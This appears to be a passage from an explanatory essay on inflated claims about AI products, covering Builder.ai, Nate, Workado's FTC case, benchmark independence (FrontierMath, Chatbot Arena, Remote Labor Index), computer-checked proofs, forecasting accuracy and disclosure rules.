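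These results are also hard to apply to startups. Listed companies publish audited accounts and hold calls with analysts, while a private company like Builder.ai or Nate can tell each investor something different. Startups depend more on their next funding round, too. My guess is that inflated claims are more common among them, but the studies of listed firms can't confirm it.

### How customers react to a false claim

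*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested commentators' usual assumption that a company caught overstating its AI will lose its customers' trust. The results, from 401 people in the United States, were more complicated than that.

Each participant imagined buying a policy from PWXL, a fictional health insurer that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. In every version of the story, the participant later fell ill, received less cover than expected, and then learned whether the company had used AI to calculate the cover. The table gives the average answers on scales from 1 to 7, where a higher betrayal score means people felt more cheated.

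| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to company | Intention to renew | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but didn't | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it didn't use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Said it didn't use AI, and didn't | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared companies that had made the same claim about using AI. An insurer that falsely claimed to use AI did no worse than one that truthfully claimed to, and the small differences between them could easily be chance. An insurer that falsely denied using AI did far worse than one whose denial was true. The researchers concluded that falsely denying AI use hurts a company but falsely claiming to use it does not, and they suggest that people have come to expect companies to exaggerate about AI.

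The averages look different if we compare companies with the same AI use but different claims about it. Of the two insurers without AI, the one that claimed to use it scored 0.95 points lower on attitude than the one that told the truth, while of the two that used AI, the one that denied it scored only 0.37 points lower than the one that admitted it. In this comparison, falsely claiming AI was associated with a larger drop in attitude than falsely denying it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla did not test these differences, but this is the relevant comparison for a company without AI that is deciding whether to claim it uses AI.

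Three of the four insurers scored about equally badly, and the exception had no connection to AI. So participants may have been reacting less to dishonesty than to the idea of AI in health insurance, which many people associate with refused claims. Adjusting for their general attitudes to AI and to insurers did not change the results, but someone can like AI in general and still not want it used to decide their cover.

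The result may not carry over to Builder.ai for another reason. PWXL's imaginary policyholders got the same disappointing cover whether or not the claim about AI was true, so the lie itself did them no harm. Some may even have been relieved that no algorithm was involved. Builder.ai's customers had been told that AI would make their apps faster and cheaper to build. If an app arrived late because the automation fell short, they had expected it sooner because of the false claim, so I would expect them to be angrier than PWXL's policyholders.

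### Who bears the cost

For customers, the harm depends on whether the product works despite the false claim. A Nate user who received the right sneakers lost little money through the deception, though a call-centre worker presumably handled billing details that the user thought only software would process. A business that plans a launch around an app can lose much more if the app is late.

Investors bear the most visible losses, as they did at Nate, but they are also best placed to protect themselves, and some do. Li found that funds specialising in AI tended to hold companies with more AI staff and to avoid those that talked about AI without employing anyone to work on it. Wen and Guo report that long-term Chinese investors sold shares in firms with a wide gap between what they said about AI and what they did, partly after visiting them.

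Inflated claims also hurt honest competitors, though less visibly. If a rival of Nate had truthfully told investors in 2021 that its software completed 40% of purchases without help, that would have looked like failure next to a claim of more than 90%, and the money would probably have gone to Nate. Matthew Podolsky, then the acting US attorney in Manhattan, said when announcing the charges that such deception "diverts capital from legitimate startups". Wen and Guo report that industries with more AI washing later produce fewer high-quality patents, though this may be because industries with few good ideas resort to more hype.

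Podolsky also argued that this kind of fraud "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs". This is plausible, since investors who can't tell good claims from bad ones may discount them all, including those of honest firms. But scepticism can also help honest firms if investors respond to a scandal by asking for proof, which gives companies with working products an advantage over those without. Scepticism hurts honest firms when investors dismiss AI claims without checking them, and a prosecutor's statement is not evidence of how often that happens.

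Investors show little sign of a general retreat from AI. CBS News puts private AI investment in the United States at $109.1 billion in 2024, two years after the press first questioned Nate's technology. The scandals may still have harmed particular companies or slowed the growth of investment.

Inflated AI claims can mislead the public twice. While the deception lasts, people think AI can already do a job that call-centre workers are doing. Once the deception is exposed, some conclude that AI can't do the job at all, and go on believing that after the technology has improved.

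Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla asked participants only about the insurer in the story, so their experiment cannot show whether exposing one company lowers trust in others. Neither they, Li, nor Wen and Guo measured the effect of Builder.ai's collapse. Researchers could measure it by telling some participants about the collapse and others about an ordinary bankruptcy, then asking both groups how much they believe an unrelated company's claims about its AI. A third group could read the false story about the 700 engineers, which would show how much of any lost trust came from the hoax.

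## How a claim about an AI system can be checked

Builder.ai claimed that AI and reusable code could make at least 80% of an app. The claim is hard to check because such a claim can be accurate and still mislead.

Suppose an app has 100 features. The company copies 80 of them from a library of reusable blocks, and developers write the other 20 by hand. The 80 copied features would have taken 5 hours each to write from scratch, or 400 hours in total. The other 20 take 20 hours each, which is also 400 hours. Reusing 80% of the features therefore saves 50% of the labour, ignoring assembly time, even though AI has written none of the code.

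Small changes move these numbers a lot. If fitting each block into the app takes an hour, the saving drops from 50% to 40%. If the developers then get an AI assistant that cuts their time on the hard features by a quarter, it saves 100 hours, or 12.5% of the original 800. The company could then truthfully say that it uses AI and that 80% of the app comes ready-made, and most customers would assume that AI is the reason so much of the app is ready-made.

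To test a claim about this company, an outsider would have to know the task, since a library that suits online shops may be useless for a hospital's booking system. They would also need to know what was measured (features, lines of code or hours) and what human help was involved, including contractors' workers. Failures have to be included, because a company that reports only the apps its customers accepted will look better than it is. So does the cost, since software that saves 400 hours of labour doesn't save money if it costs more than the wages for those hours. A testable version might read: "For online shops with about 100 features, our library cuts developers' time from 800 hours to 480, assembly included. Four of our last 50 customers rejected the app. The average price was $30,000." Anyone with access to the project records could check this.

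### Demonstrations and sellers' own figures

A demonstration shows that a system produced a result once. The seller usually picks the task, may have rehearsed it, and can hide the people doing the work, as Nate allegedly did when investors tried its shopping app. Even an honest demonstration leaves out the failures. Buyers can learn more by bringing their own task on the day, asking for several runs, and asking who worked on the result afterwards. In New Delhi, asking that last question would have revealed the five weeks of human work that followed an hour of work by Builder.ai's software.

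A seller's own accuracy figure can look rigorous and still mislead, even if nobody invented it. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, traced the figure to an undergraduate thesis. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the underlying model and published their test results. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado used the result for academic text to advertise the tool to marketers, who write very different material. It also falsely said the tool had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

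On a mix of human and AI-written text from outside academia, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. The first figure covers all the texts and the second only the AI-written ones, but the FTC confused them too. Its press release called 53% the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". If the test set was half human and half AI, and both figures come from the same run, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, since the average of 96 and 53 is about 74.5. A coin toss would get only half of them right. That 96% would matter much more than the 53% to a student afraid of a false accusation, though the tool was still a poor buy for a marketer who wanted to know whether AI text would be detected.

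Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, final since August 2025, bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must keep the test data, any records of how it kept training and test data apart, and its reasons for thinking the test data resemble what customers will submit. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require third-party testing, but it declined, saying the order already dealt with the conduct.

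The order requires Workado to hold evidence for its claims but gives customers no right to read it. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) mentions a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although one of its definitions still refers to a provision on a "public statement".

### What makes a test independent

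An independent evaluation is a test that someone other than the system's maker or seller designs, runs and reports. Workado's case shows that an outsider's test is not enough if the seller chooses which result to quote.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that not telling them was a mistake. He said that the contract had limited what Epoch could disclose, that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a set that OpenAI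 could not see.

Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken its promise. But when Epoch tested the version of o3 available to customers in April 2025, it scored about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's run. Epoch offered innocent explanations, such as OpenAI using more computing power or a different selection of problems. These may well be right, but a customer who had chosen o3 because of the 25% score would still have reason to be disappointed.

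The episode involves all the main conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators need access to the version customers will buy, at settings those customers can afford. They need the freedom to publish even bad results, and Epoch's contract had kept it from disclosing even who was paying. The company under test can fund the evaluation, because somebody has to pay the mathematicians, but readers need to know about the funding before they see the score. The developer must not have seen the test items. A held-back set helps detect memorisation, because a model that had merely memorised the other problems would do worse on it.

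A published score can also mislead if a company takes a test many times and publishes only its best result. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which results to make public. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, just by chance.

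The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer could submit several versions, and they disputed some of the paper's figures. Equal access is an answer to the charge of favouritism, though it doesn't remove the luck. Fresh votes on the released version would remove it, and if the versions really differ in quality, picking the best one is ordinary product development. (Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They too had an interest.)

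### Results on real paid work

A benchmark can meet all these conditions and still test something that no customer would pay for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *Remote Labor Index* by using projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The projects, which range from game development to architecture, took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, so that developers can't train on them.

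The index's automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects out of 230. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 95 projects. This figure comes from a seller's launch announcement, but the private projects and human judges make it much harder to inflate than Workado's. Anyone still relying on the 2025 result 13 months later would have been badly out of date.

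The rate gives no credit for partly finished projects. An agent that finishes nine-tenths of every project to a professional standard and botches the rest scores zero, so 41.3% doesn't mean that people must do the other 58.7% of the work. The rate also counts a $50 logo the same as a $10,000 animation. The researchers therefore also report the dollar value of the completed projects, which can give a different result, just as measuring by hours and by features did for the invented app.

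Testing Natasha on the index would not have settled the argument over Builder.ai. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development (the servers and databases behind an app) because it was hard to judge on their web platform, and they left out projects that required contact with people. Back-end development and contact with people make up a good deal of app-building. The closest equivalent test would be to give the same 50 app orders to Builder.ai and to an ordinary agency, then compare the hours, price, delays and defects.

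### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, which promotes the proof checker Lean, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code.

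That leaves around 400 manuscripts that human readers have to check. OpenAI warned in its own notes that some results without such code might be wrong, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). The company withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traced all three to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Nobody can read 722 research papers in a day, so three in 722 can't be treated as the error rate.

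OpenAI disclosed more about its failures than sellers usually do. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them (372). Chen cites OpenAI's estimate that each result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If every failed attempt took as much, the total was about 32 hours per problem with a result (4,000 × 3 ÷ 372), which is still very little computing power for an open problem in mathematics.

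Even when a proof is perfect, someone has to confirm that the formal statement in the code matches the problem that mathematicians cared about. Proof checkers also don't assess academic conduct. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints about OpenAI's earlier papers. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the papers' correctness and would make small updates.

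More important for the comparison with Builder.ai, a proof checker accepts a valid proof whether a person or a model wrote it. The proofs establish that the theorems are true, but the claim that a model found them with little human help needs separate evidence, ideally from outsiders who give the model new problems. Nobody has a good reason to suspect that hidden workers wrote these proofs, because no company could hire people who solve hundreds of open problems on demand. Developers who can build a login screen are much easier to find, so the question of human help matters much more for an app company.

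### Why blanket distrust also fails

Applying the same discount to every AI company's claims is easier than checking them, but it is unreliable. Halving Workado's 98.3% gives about 49%, close to the 53.2% of AI-written text that the model caught. The same discount would have been wrong for FrontierMath, where models did reach 94% by September 2026.

That last figure comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public greatly underestimated progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics,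 until about 2054. Benjamin Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had been accused of falling for hype, so a finding of too little hype suits him. A different selection looks worse for the companies. The anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger tracks the "loudest" predictions. By September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five and marked four as missed, including predictions that AI would write 90% of code and outsmart any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, though, and loud predictions are probably more extreme than typical ones. Many of the misses were about timing, which fits Todd's rule of thumb. Todd agrees that the sceptics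 were right about the economy, where large effects on output and employment have not yet appeared.

Forecasts about a whole field are also a poor guide to what one company's product does today. Builder.ai overstated its own AI in 2018, but its 2019 forecast for automatic programming was far too pessimistic. A sceptic who assumed both statements were equally over-optimistic would have judged the product more accurately but underestimated the technology even more than Builder.ai did.

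### What the rules require

Governments need this kind of evidence too, because a law that restricts AI systems above some level of ability depends on measuring that ability accurately. The companies that build the systems do most of this measuring.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a partial remedy in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation for the most advanced models that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the legislation would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and let the government block training or releases.

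Evaluators inside a company would have much better access than Epoch had to o3, and could see the failed runs and the human help that a demonstration leaves out. Their independence would depend on who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish a finding that the company dislikes. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. Amodei argues that only a legal mandate can "ensure universal compliance".

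David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and don't work for the many small custom models inside businesses. He is right that fixed costs hurt small companies more, since an audit that a large company could easily afford could put a startup out of business. But his objection is strongest against a rule that covers everyone. Lawmakers can limit the heaviest duties to companies above a certain size, though the rules would then miss dangerous smaller models, which safety advocates also worry about. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the plan closely, but it doesn't make the plan wrong.

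Some AI developers already have a legal duty to disclose information about their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document their test results for regulators and to explain the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them.

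None of these would have done much about Builder.ai. It rented its language models, so Amodei's plan and SB 53 would have applied to its suppliers. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, Builder.ai would mostly have received disclosures rather than made them. Critics accused it of presenting human work as AI, which California's and the EU's rules against passing off a machine as a person don't cover.

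The FTC's ordinary power over deceptive practices fits much better, and it doesn't depend on who trained a model or how large the model is. The agency has recently used it on the largest companies as well. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had demanded documents from both while investigating possible consumer protection violations. The FTC charged that Workado's claim of 98% accuracy was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so the agency only had to prove that Workado lacked evidence for the claim, not that the tool was bad. If Builder.ai made its claims about speed and price to American customers, the FTC could have asked for the project records behind them. Statements to investors, like those in the Nate case, fall to the SEC and prosecutors.

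This kind of enforcement is slow and starts only when someone at the agency takes an interest. Workado's advertising began by November 2022, and the final order came almost three years later. With the same delay, an order over Builder.ai's 2018 claims would have come in 2021, well before investors put in another $250 million.
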